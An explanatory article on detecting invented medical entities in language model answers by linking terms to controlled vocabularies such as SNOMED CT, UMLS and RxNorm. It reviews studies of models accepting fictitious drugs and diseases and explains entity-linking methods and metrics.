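# Checking medical language model answers against controlled vocabularies to catch invented conditions, drugs and procedures

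## Invented medical entities and the vocabularies that can expose them

Large language models sometimes produce invented entities, which are conditions, drugs, tests, procedures or body parts presented as real although they do not exist. Unlike most other fields, medicine has controlled vocabularies that can help catch these errors. These are curated lists of medical concepts with their accepted names and codes, which health services and libraries use to keep records consistent. A program can look up each medical term from a conversation in such a list and flag any that are missing.

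In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented a drug name, dimicillin, by joining a meaningless stem, "dimi-", to "-cillin", the ending of ampicillin and other penicillins. They then searched Google to check that no such drug existed. The World Health Organization standardises many drug-name endings to indicate a drug's class, so a person with medical training would guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic, but would probably also notice never having heard of it. Language models made the same guess with less caution and described the drug as a treatment for bacterial infections. The problem is not limited to drug endings. *PhantomBench* (2026) is a collection of more than 60,000 non-existent terms from several fields, and none of the 23 models tested reliably declined to answer questions about them.

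Suppose a patient pastes a medication list into a chatbot and asks whether metformin, lisinopril and dimicillin interact. Dimicillin is not a real drug, but a model may treat it as one. Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, studied whether models can identify fabricated medications, and Mo and colleagues cite that work for the finding that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

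A vocabulary check on this conversation starts by finding the three mentions, the stretches of text that name a medical entity. The software then tries to assign each mention to a concept in the vocabulary. Researchers call these two steps together entity linking. Metformin and lisinopril match at once, but dimicillin has no exact match. Because patients and doctors often misspell drug names, the software then searches for similar names, and a similarity search nearly always returns something. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool of this kind in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, and it retrieved the five closest names for each mention.

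A person or program must therefore decide whether the closest name is the same drug misspelt or the mention matches nothing in the vocabulary. The second verdict is a no-match decision, known in the research literature as NIL prediction. After a no-match decision, the system can block the answer, warn the user, ask what was on the label, or send the draft back to the model for correction. The right action depends on how the answer uses the term. A filter that blocked every answer containing an unmatched term would also block a good reply to this patient, such as "I can find no drug called dimicillin, please check the packet".

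Tying a model's output to an outside source in this way is a form of grounding. Researchers have more often used medical vocabularies for other purposes. *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) reviewed 37 studies from 2018 to 2023 that combined language models with the vocabulary SNOMED CT. Most of the models were small by present standards. Twenty-eight of the studies put the vocabulary into the model's inputs, chiefly as extra training text, and only five had the model consult it as an external source while running.

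### What an entry contains

SNOMED CT is also a good place to see what the software has to match against. Its basic unit is the concept, which SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* defines as a unique clinical meaning. Each concept has one code, a number that carries no meaning a human could read off it, and any number of names. The entry for a heart attack looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
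|---|---|
| Code | 22298006 |
| Fully specified name | Myocardial infarction (disorder) |
| Synonyms in US English | Myocardial infarction; Cardiac infarction; Heart attack; Infarction of heart; MI - myocardial infarction; Myocardial infarct |
| Relation "is a" | Disease (64572001) |
| Relation "finding site" | Myocardium structure, the heart muscle (74281007) |
| Relation "associated morphology" | Infarct, tissue that has died for want of blood (55641003) |

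The names come from SNOMED International's *Synonym* and the relations from SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation*. Synonyms for a concept share its code, so "heart attack" in a patient's question and "cardiac infarction" in a hospital letter have the same code. But only the fully specified name has to be unique. Two concepts may share a synonym, so software that has matched a name has not necessarily identified the intended concept.

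A vocabulary that records formal relations between concepts is an ontology, and a computer can reason over it. In an example from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, pneumonia is an infectious disease of the lung, and viral pneumonia has a virus as its causative agent. A program can infer from the first two relations that viral pneumonia is an infectious disease of the lung.

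SNOMED CT's relations record only what is necessarily true of a concept. Crushing chest pain, sweating and raised cardiac enzymes are typical of a heart attack, but some heart attacks occur without them, so SNOMED International treats them as uncertain knowledge and keeps them out of the ontology. Much of what a patient would want to know about a heart attack is left out for the same reason, which limits how much of a chatbot's answer the relations can be used to check.

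### The main vocabularies

SNOMED CT is the broadest single vocabulary for clinical records. It includes findings, procedures, body structures and organisms, and more than eighty countries use it. SNOMED International, which maintains it, counts more than 360,000 concepts in the international edition (*What is SNOMED CT?*). New editions appear monthly; the November 2026 edition came out on 30 October, according to the National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026). Countries can add their own extensions, so a code can be present in one country's copy and absent from another's. The US Edition, for example, combines the international content with an American supplement.

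The US National Library of Medicine compiles the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) from many vocabularies, merging entries that have the same meaning. The 2026AA release, of May 2026, holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies, according to the library's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). A year earlier, the 2025AA release held 3.45 million concepts, and about 61% of its names were English, according to the library's *Statistics* for that release. Because the UMLS is so large, a name missing from it is more suspicious than one missing from a single specialist list, but it also contains more similar names that an invented name could be confused with.

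The other vocabularies are narrower, and the UMLS incorporates most of them. RxNorm, also from the National Library of Medicine, gives standard names to drugs on the American market and links brands to their ingredients, strengths and dose forms. It would be the obvious first place to check for dimicillin in the United States. LOINC, maintained by the Regenstrief Institute, lists laboratory tests and other clinical measurements. MeSH, or Medical Subject Headings, is the National Library of Medicine's set of headings for indexing biomedical literature.

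The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) sorts diseases and causes of death for statistics, and many countries also use it for billing. Because every case needs a category, ICD includes residual categories for "other specified" diseases, and a coder could file a nonexistent condition under one of them. SNOMED International publishes a map from its own concepts to the tenth revision, ICD-10, and updates it with each edition, according to the release notes for the *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026).

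Two other lists specialise in rare disease, where unfamiliarity is least reliable as a sign that a name is invented. The Human Phenotype Ontology, produced by a research consortium called the Monarch Initiative, covers patients' abnormal features, such as an unusually small jaw. Orphanet, coordinated by the French medical research institute Inserm, catalogues the rare diseases themselves. SNOMED International works with Orphanet to keep its rare-disease entries aligned with those in SNOMED CT.

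### Existence, faithfulness and truth

Looking up a name or code in any of these lists is an existence check, which shows only whether it is in the vocabulary. The check doesn't show whether the entity is mentioned in the patient's record or other source the model is working from (researchers call this faithfulness), or whether the claim about the entity is true, though people often expect it to show both.

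A summary can be faithful to its source and still name a drug that does not exist. The patient's medication list includes metformin, lisinopril and dimicillin, an invented drug. A summary that repeats all three is faithful to the list, so a program that compared the two would find no error.

A vocabulary check cannot catch a fabricated entry that names a real drug. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) scores models on Indian outpatient prescriptions against a reference reading of each sheet, and it counts a real drug as a fabrication if the doctor did not prescribe it. In its test of four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, most fabrications in the medication fields concerned the generic name, which the sheet does not print and the model has to infer. An invented active ingredient on an otherwise real row was more common than a wholly invented drug. "Invented" here means unsupported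 by the reference reading, so an existence check would catch such an error only if the ingredient were not a real substance.

A medical claim can be false even when everything it names exists. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed the medicines of British patients and repeatedly made mistakes about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. It implied in one case that Monomil XL contained clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid. The paper suggests automatic lookups of drug composition in the British National Formulary and in dm+d, the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices, as a possible remedy. That seems right, but it is harder than checking whether a name exists, because the program has to extract the claim "this brand contains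 that ingredient" and compare it with a recorded relation. It also works only for the kinds of facts that a vocabulary records. With SNOMED CT, a program could confirm that a heart attack affects the heart muscle, but not that it tends to cause chest pain. Factual errors made up only 14% of the failures in the NHS evaluation, so even a perfect lookup of facts would not have prevented most of the failures.

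### Where invented entities come from and what form they take

The user introduced the name dimicillin to the chatbot. An invented entity can also come from a published source, as bixonimania did. A researcher made up this skin condition to test AI systems, and several popular chatbots later offered it as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Dimicillin and bixonimania are both planted terms, meaning that a person put them into a prompt or a publication. Models can also invent entities unaided. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested models on the Chinese pharmacist licensing examination, found that several made up drug names when answering obscure or detailed questions.

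The source of an invented term determines how early software can check for it. If the term is in a user's message or a web page the model has just retrieved, software can screen it before the model starts writing. If the term came from a bogus source in the training text, or had no source, software can first check for it in the model's draft. When software screens only the draft, the model may have already built its whole answer around a nonexistent drug that the user mentioned.

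Invented entities can be names or codes. A model that helps with medical records may have to write SNOMED CT codes, and because it generates a code piece by piece, like any other text, it can produce a plausible number that belongs to no concept. Born and colleagues, who work for Emtelligent, a company with a competing product, found that 11% to 19% of the codes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 wrote without a search tool were missing from the March 2025 US Edition of SNOMED CT. They distinguish this failure from what they call an alignment error, in which the code is real but belongs to a different concept.

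Codes are easier to check than names because a program only has to look for an exact match in the release, without allowing for spelling variants or synonyms. But if a model wrote "dimicillin" beside the real code for ampicillin, a check on the code alone would pass the entry. To catch the error, the program would have to compare the name in the text with the code's accepted names.

### False alarms and missed inventions

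An existence check can err by flagging a real entity, which is a false alarm, or by failing to flag an invented one, which is a missed invention.

| | The check raises a flag | The check raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| The entity is invented | Correct flag: dimicillin matches nothing | Missed invention: the software takes dimicillin for a misspelling of a real penicillin |
| The entity is real | False alarm: a British brand name is missing from an American drug list | Correct pass: metformin matches its entry |

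Some false alarms occur because a real entity's name is missing from the software's copy of the vocabulary. This can result from a coverage gap, where the vocabulary lacks the entity or one of its names, or from lag, the time between an entity coming into medical use and appearing in the software's copy. Either can happen even when the linking software works correctly. The linking software can also cause a false alarm by failing to match a misspelt name to an existing entry.

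False alarms matter more when invented entities are rare. If 10 of 1,000 mentions are invented, a check that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will raise about 50 false alarms, so most of the mentions it flags will be real. If 200 were invented, as they might be in a laboratory test full of planted terms, the same check would produce 180 correct flags and 40 false alarms. A check can therefore look much better in such a test than it would in a clinic.

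Designers can adjust how close a match has to be, but reducing false warnings about real terms makes the checker more likely to accept invented ones. Under strict matching, a patient who types "amoxicilin" with one l gets a warning about a real antibiotic. Looser matching removes that warning, but if it is loose enough, it also matches the invented drug dimicillin to a real penicillin.

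## How models answer when a condition or drug does not exist

There would be little reason to look terms up in a vocabulary if language models could reliably recognise invented ones themselves. Researchers have tested whether they can by putting invented terms into medical questions and counting how often models treat them as real.

### Planted terms in clinical questions

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, clinical or radiological sign, or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

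Six models responded to the cases. A response failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Because responses that left out the detail also passed, the pass rate may overstate how often the models detected it as wrong.

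With default settings, the models failed on 66% of the cases on average, with individual rates from about 50% to 82%. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) did worst. Omar and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. This made no significant difference, so the errors were probably the models' most likely answers rather than a result of random sampling.

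Every case in that test contained a planted term, whereas Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, mixed questions containing planted terms with ordinary ones. Between 26 May and 2 June 2026, they put 100 orthodontics questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, without web access or special instructions. Forty-five of the questions contained a fabricated element. In 20 of these it was the subject of the question, and in the other 25 it was a detail in a realistic question, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones.

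This audit found hallucinations in 90% of the replies, but most were citations that the researchers could not verify. The 225 replies to the planted questions are a better guide to how models handle invented entities. Only 50 of them contained any of 36 listed phrases expressing doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42% of its replies and Llama 3.3 in 9%. Phrase matching can miss a rejection worded in some other way, but the rates are low enough that this seems unlikely to explain them fully.

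Allaf and Ozcan classed 27% of the replies to questions with a planted invention as capable of changing a patient's treatment, for example because they described a non-existent protocol in detail. The figure was 2% for the other 55 questions. Part of this gap arises because the coding rules covered invented protocols only when the question contained an invention. Comparing only the questions with inventions avoids that problem. The rate was 29% when the invention was the subject of the question and 25% when it was a passing detail, so models did about equally badly on both.

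The five models also tended to succeed or fail on the same questions, though the coding rules account for some of this too. This overlap is a reason to doubt that a second model would reliably catch the first one's mistakes.

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen used software to generate the invented terms in *PhantomBench* in bulk. The software takes a real term and replaces half its words, either with words from other real terms or with blends of two words. For example, it turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It then searches a corpus of 3.4 billion documents for each new term and discards any that appear even once, which removed 28% of the candidates.

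Nearly half of the 62,411 entries in the final collection are medical. They include "hemophilia lymphoma", coined words such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", and "urodynamic carotid stenosis", which adds a word for the flow of urine to the name of a real narrowing of the neck arteries.

A phrase can be absent from the corpus and still describe something real. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor might read "levamisole dermatitis", another of the entries, as a rash caused by the drug. The scoring partly allows for this, because a model passes if it presents its explanation as a guess from the parts of the term. Jung and Gonen also had Gemini 2.5 Flash search Google for 2,260 of the entries. The model flagged 4.6% as existing, and removing those did not change the findings.

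The results depended heavily on how the question was put. When the question was whether a term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6.3% of 1,060 invented terms, about half of them medical. When the question was what the term meant, it explained 41.6% of them as if they were real. Google's earlier models show the same pattern:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
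|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

(The figures are the share of invented terms that each model treated as real.)

Jung and Gonen attribute much of the gap to the fact that asking what a term means presupposes that it has a meaning. The kind of answer the question calls for seems to matter as well, because asking when a term originated presupposes just as much, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 14% of the terms when asked that. A date is a specific fact that the model does not have, whereas many descriptions would sound acceptable as a meaning. Questions about a term's etymology, uses and relation to other terms are similarly open, and they also produced more failures than questions about dates and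 places.

Models can also accept a false premise when they have the information needed to reject it. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models that could match brand names to generic drug names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests for false medication information that contradicted those matches. The drugs were real, but the result may help explain how a model can deny that a term exists in one conversation and explain the term in another.

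Models were most likely to explain invented terms made from familiar words. *PhantomBench* includes results for six small open models on separate sets of medical terms. When asked for a meaning, Mistral 7B explained 69% of the terms made from disease names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", but only 24% of those in the set that includes "Clutterine". Llama 3.1 8B explained 38% and 8%, and the other four models also explained a larger share of the terms made from disease names. In a phrase like "hemophilia lymphoma", each word supplies part of a plausible description.

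Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral 7B did worse than the Mistral model it is based on, treating 76% as real compared with 67%.

The models also treated invented terms much like rare real ones. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented terms correlated strongly with the rate for rare terms (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). Declining to answer is therefore a sign that a term is unfamiliar to the model, but it is a poor way to tell an invented disease from a rare one. A vocabulary that lists rare diseases could make that distinction.

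Even when a model rejects the invented term, its reply may need checking. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models had declined to answer. Twenty-three of the replies also included specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or non-existent.

### What a drug's ending contributes

Drug names can help show how a model gets from an unfamiliar word to a confident description. Mo and colleagues took 653 real drugs whose names contain standard affixes, mostly endings such as "-cillin", and replaced parts of each name with nonsense. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with multiple-choice questions that included the option "non-existent drug" and with questions like those a patient might ask, such as whether the drug was effective for a certain condition.

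Models treated invented drugs as real much more often when the name combined a nonsense stem with a real drug ending than when the whole name was nonsense. This also happened when the researchers attached a real ending to an everyday word, as in "tablecillin". Two models with medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, often treated even complete nonsense words as medicines.

Mo and colleagues compared four versions of a name to measure how much a model relies on each part of it. The probabilities below, made up for illustration, represent how strongly a model favours the definition "penicillin antibiotic" when given each name.

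| Stem | Ending | Name | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | ampicillin | 0.90 |
| Nonsense | Real | dimicillin | 0.70 |
| Real | Nonsense | ampiglimto | 0.20 |
| Nonsense | Nonsense | dimiglimto | 0.10 |

The total signal is the difference between the real name and complete nonsense, here 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Three scores divide it up:

- The affix score is the share that the real ending produces by itself: (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75.
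- The stem score is the share that the real stem produces by itself: (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.125.
- The holistic score is the share that appears only when the real stem and the real ending occur together: (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.125.

The scores add up to 1. In this example, the model would have recognised ampicillin mainly by its ending and would hold little information specific to the drug. The researchers averaged each score over ten nonsense variants of every name. They could score only open models, because the calculation needs the models' internal probabilities.

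On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 of the 653 real drugs and mainly on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. In OLMo-3-7B, whose training text is public, the holistic score was higher for drugs that appeared more often in that text. The correlation was weak (0.17 to 0.19), but it is consistent with the idea that models rely on endings when their training text contains little about a drug.

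Relying on the ending of a drug's name causes errors about real drugs too. OLMo's affix score for antazoline, an antihistamine, was 2.27. A score above 1 means the ending influenced the model more on a nonsense stem than in the drug's real name. When asked about antazoline, the model described the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant with the same ending. An existence check would pass that answer because both drugs are real.

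Mo and colleagues annotated 70 answers that treated a fictitious drug as real. In 31% of them, every claim could be traced to a real drug, and in another 47%, some claims could. Altogether, 55 of the 70 answers contained information about a real drug. An answer about the fictitious drug dimicillin might therefore describe penicillins fairly accurately under the wrong name. A program that checked only the diseases and side effects in such an answer could miss the error, because the drug's name might be the only invented term.

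The models' answers seldom revealed how they had been reached. When Qwen2.5-7B had to explain its choices for 70 fictitious drugs, it picked the definition suggested by the drug name's ending 33 times without mentioning the ending, and mentioned it in only 8 further cases. Most answers that accepted a fictitious drug also expressed no uncertainty.

Drug-like endings cannot fully explain these mistakes, because the Pokémon names that models mistook for drugs in the work by Henry and colleagues generally lack them. The models may have made the mistake simply because the names appeared among real drugs in medication lists.

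### A planted disease on the web

In all of these tests the question contained the invented term, but bixonimania, an invented condition, reached chatbots through the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students where language models get their information. She published two blog posts about it in March 2024, according to the newsletter aicentral, and two preprints followed.

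She left plenty of clues that the paper was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", his university does not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory. The text also states that the entire paper is made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts these replies from a report in Nature. Some of the replies were to questions that named bixonimania, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

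Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, a condition she had invented, only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. In a conversation like that, the user never types the invented name, so screening the user's messages would not catch it.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. The dates suggest that live web search also played a part, because the chatbots were repeating the term within weeks of the first blog posts, and companies usually need months to train and release a model.

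Three researchers at an institute in India then cited the fake preprints as legitimate sources in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Their paper was retracted after the hoax became known. Until then, a chatbot searching for a reputable source on bixonimania could have found one. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the condition look more credible to the models.

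### Inventions that nobody planted

Models also invent entities without being prompted to. The best-known example is in Google's 2024 research paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. In the paper, a model's reading of a brain scan mentioned an old infarct in the left "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The model had apparently combined the names of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

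The Verge reported in August 2025 that neurologist Bryan Moore had pointed out the error to Google. The company called it a misspelling and corrected a blog post containing the same phrase. A specialist would probably guess the intended meaning, but a hurried reader might associate the infarct with the basilar artery, where a stroke is a different and often more dangerous problem.

Other cases are less well documented. The made-up drug names in answers to the Chinese pharmacist examination appeared without fake terms being planted in the questions, and the patient-safety organisation ECRI found that chatbots had invented anatomy when answering medical questions, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

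It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. The orthodontic audit included 55 questions without a planted term, but its rules for detecting invented protocols and appliances did not apply to them. If the rate is low, most of a vocabulary check's flags would be false alarms, though the errors it caught could still be harmful.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of the models in these tests now have successors, and the evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. In *PhantomBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, explaining more invented terms.

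*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports more encouraging results. It asked 57 models to classify 200 invented microbe names and told them to answer "NA" if they did not know a species. GPT-5 nano wrongly classified 0.5% of the names and GPT-5 2.5%, while the small Llama 3.2 3B classified 92%. The task was easier than answering a patient's question because the models could answer "NA" without having to challenge what a user had said.

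The closest evidence for late-2026 models comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Its AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

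These numbers show that developers can make guessing rare, but that some of the most capable models still guess often. The rates don't apply directly to invented drugs, because the test questions cover general knowledge and have correct answers, whereas a question about dimicillin rests on the false assumption that the drug exists. A model that is good at admitting ignorance could still accept an invented drug as real because a patient says they are taking it.

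### Warnings, web searches and direct questions

A developer can reduce these errors with less effort than a vocabulary check takes, most simply by adding a warning to the prompt. Omar and colleagues added one line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average rate at which models went along with the invented detail fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%, which is a large improvement for one sentence but still leaves many errors.

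All 300 cases contained a planted term, so the experiment could not show whether the warning also made models flag real tests and conditions as doubtful. Other results suggest it might. When Mo and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, the models accepted fewer fictitious drugs but also recognised slightly fewer real ones. In *PhantomBench*, the small models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones. A warning may therefore reduce missed inventions but increase false alarms, as stricter matching does in a vocabulary check.

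Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots now often search the web before they answer, and that this helps in many cases, probably because a search for an invented term returns nothing and the model uses that as evidence that the term isn't real. A search would work well for an invented drug name like dimicillin, as long as no web pages mentioned it.

The inventor of bixonimania, a fake condition, planted pages about it online. For a time, these were most of the pages that mentioned it, so a web search would have seemed to confirm that it existed. The same search today would also find press coverage of the hoax and a Wikipedia article about it. Web search is least dependable before anyone has exposed an invention. A controlled vocabulary has an advantage here because a condition described in a blog post doesn't become an entry unless an editor accepts it.

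Jung and Gonen point out other limits. A search for a rare but real term may return a few pages, and the model may still describe the term wrongly because it learned little about it in training. Searches in languages other than English may find too little about real terms, so the model wrongly treats them as unknown. Some hospitals and other institutions cannot send queries to the open web for privacy or security reasons. They could still use a local copy of a vocabulary, since the software can look up a term without sending patient information anywhere.

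A developer could also use the gap between the two kinds of question in *PhantomBench* by having software ask the model separately whether each medical term in a patient's message exists before the model answers the patient. Gemini 3.6 Flash would then have accepted about 6% of the invented terms instead of explaining 42% of them. The check would still depend on what the model learned in training, however, so the model might answer that a rare disease does not exist if the disease seldom appeared in its training data. The software would also have to identify each term in the message first, as a vocabulary check does.

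## Finding medical terms in an answer and linking them to a vocabulary

Entity linking finds medical terms in a text and matches them to vocabulary entries. Researchers developed it mostly to turn hospital notes and research papers into data that a computer can search. It was the most common task in the SNOMED CT studies that Chang and Sung reviewed (15 of 37). The same software can check a chatbot's answer, but a linker that does well on hospital notes may be poor at noticing an invented term.

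### One sentence, step by step

A chatbot might tell a patient, "The CT head revealed no internal hemorrhage, so you can keep taking dimicillin." The words up to "hemorrhage" are an example from *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025). The rest was added here to include an invented antibiotic, dimicillin.

The software first detects the mentions, which here are "CT head", "internal hemorrhage" and "dimicillin", and finds where each one starts and ends. If it shortened "CT head" to "CT", it would link the mention to the entry for a type of scan instead of the entry for that particular procedure.

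Next, the software expands abbreviations. Expanding "CT" to "computed tomography" is easy, but many medical abbreviations have several meanings. In the UMLS, "AD" can stand for Alzheimer's disease, atopic dermatitis, actinomycin D or admitting diagnosis (Kartchner, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biomedical Entity Linking Models*).

The software then searches the vocabulary for candidate concepts. For "CT head", these might be computed tomography of the head, computed tomography of the neck and magnetic resonance imaging of the head. The search must be fast because it covers hundreds of thousands of names or more. It should also return plenty of candidates, because the software can't later choose a concept that the search missed.

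A slower program ranks the candidates, often using the words around the mention. If the text near "AD" describes itching, atopic dermatitis should rank first. For "CT head", the software outputs the code 303653007 (computed tomography of the head) and the mention's position in the text.

The software can link "internal hemorrhage" to a concept for bleeding even though the term is negated in the sentence. Davidson and colleagues' annotators also ignored negation. An existence check can ignore it too, because the term is real whether or not the patient has the condition.

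A search for "dimicillin" might return ampicillin and dicloxacillin. The software would have to reject both, which is a separate problem from choosing between them.

### Precision, recall and overlap

If an answer contains ten medical mentions and a linker outputs eight links, six of them correct, its precision is the share of its links that are correct, 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Its recall is the share of the mentions that it linked correctly, 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

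Many tests skip detection and give the linker the correct mentions. Researchers then usually report recall@1, the share of mentions for which the top-ranked concept is correct. Recall@5 counts a mention as a success if the correct concept is among the top five.

These measures need a rule for links that cover slightly the wrong text. Davidson and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of characters that the linker and the annotators both assigned to a concept by the number that either assigned to it. If "CT head" is the only mention of its concept, the scores are:

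| Text that the linker assigns to "computed tomography of head" | Characters in common | Characters covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CT head" | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| "CT" | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| "CT head revealed" | 7 | 16 | 0.44 |
| None, because it links "CT head" to another concept | 0 | 7 | 0.00 |

The main score, macro IoU, is an average over concepts, so a disease mentioned once counts as much as one mentioned a hundred times. Suppose a set of notes mentions high blood pressure nine times and a rare kidney stone once. A linker that finds every mention of high blood pressure but misses the kidney stone gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.50. Weighting the concepts by their number of mentions would give 0.90. If the linker also assigns text to a third concept that the notes never mention, that concept scores zero, and the macro score falls to 0.33.

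Macro IoU is stricter than an existence check needs. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) gives the example of a linker that selects "renal calculus" (kidney stone) where the annotators chose "staghorn calculus", a particular kind of kidney stone. The linker scores zero, as it would for an unrelated disease, but an existence check would still correctly find that the patient's condition is real.

### Dictionaries, embeddings, rankers and language models

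The simplest linkers look for vocabulary names in the text. *Fast and Effective Biomedical Entity Linking Using a Dual Encoder* (2021) lists MetaMap, cTAKES and QuickUMLS among the established tools. These mostly work from the form of the words, though QuickUMLS accepts approximate matches and so can tolerate some misspellings. The KIRI team, which won the competition, also built a dictionary from the phrases that annotators had linked in the training notes, expanded it with outside resources and searched new notes for its entries.

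Dictionary matching works poorly when two names for the same thing share no words, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Embedding methods deal with this by turning each name into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SapBERT, a widely used example, is a small language model trained on sets of UMLS synonyms so that names for the same concept get similar vectors. To link a mention, the software computes its vector and finds the names with the closest vectors.

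A single vector can blur small differences that matter. *BELXTR* (Garda and Leser, 2026) instead keeps a vector for each piece of a name. It matches each piece of the mention to the most similar piece of the candidate name, then averages the match scores. As an example with made-up scores, suppose the protein "α2-microglobulin" is split into two pieces. Against the name "β2-microglobulin", "α2" might have a best match of 0.3 and "microglobulin" a match of 1.0, for an average of 0.65. Against its own name, both pieces would score 1.0. The extra detail makes the search slower. On one graphics card, BELXTR processed 2.4 abstracts per second, compared with 15.9 for a single-vector version.

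SapBERT compares names without using the rest of the sentence, so it cannot determine which meaning of "AD" a writer intended. Trained rankers can, because they use the mention's context when scoring each candidate. ArboEL, one of the most accurate, retrieves candidates with vectors and then scores them this way. SNOBERT, the runner-up in the competition, also has two stages, with one model selecting candidates and another matching them to concepts (Kulyabin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2024, *SNOBERT*).

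Rankers usually need many labelled examples, which are scarce in medicine because clinicians have to write them and patient records are private. Songsiritat reduced this need by training rankers on the vocabulary. Each ranker was given a synonym and had to pick its concept from a list that included the concept's parent and closest relatives. After this exercise and general training on unlabelled notes, one ranker picked the right concept from ten options for 71% of mentions whose concepts never appeared in the labelled notes. Further training on those labelled notes raised this to 83%.

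Large language models can also link terms to vocabulary codes, but they often make codes up when asked for them directly. Bathala, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *BioEL*, consider them unreliable even for proposing candidate matches. Developers therefore tend to use another program to find the candidates, then ask the language model to choose among them.

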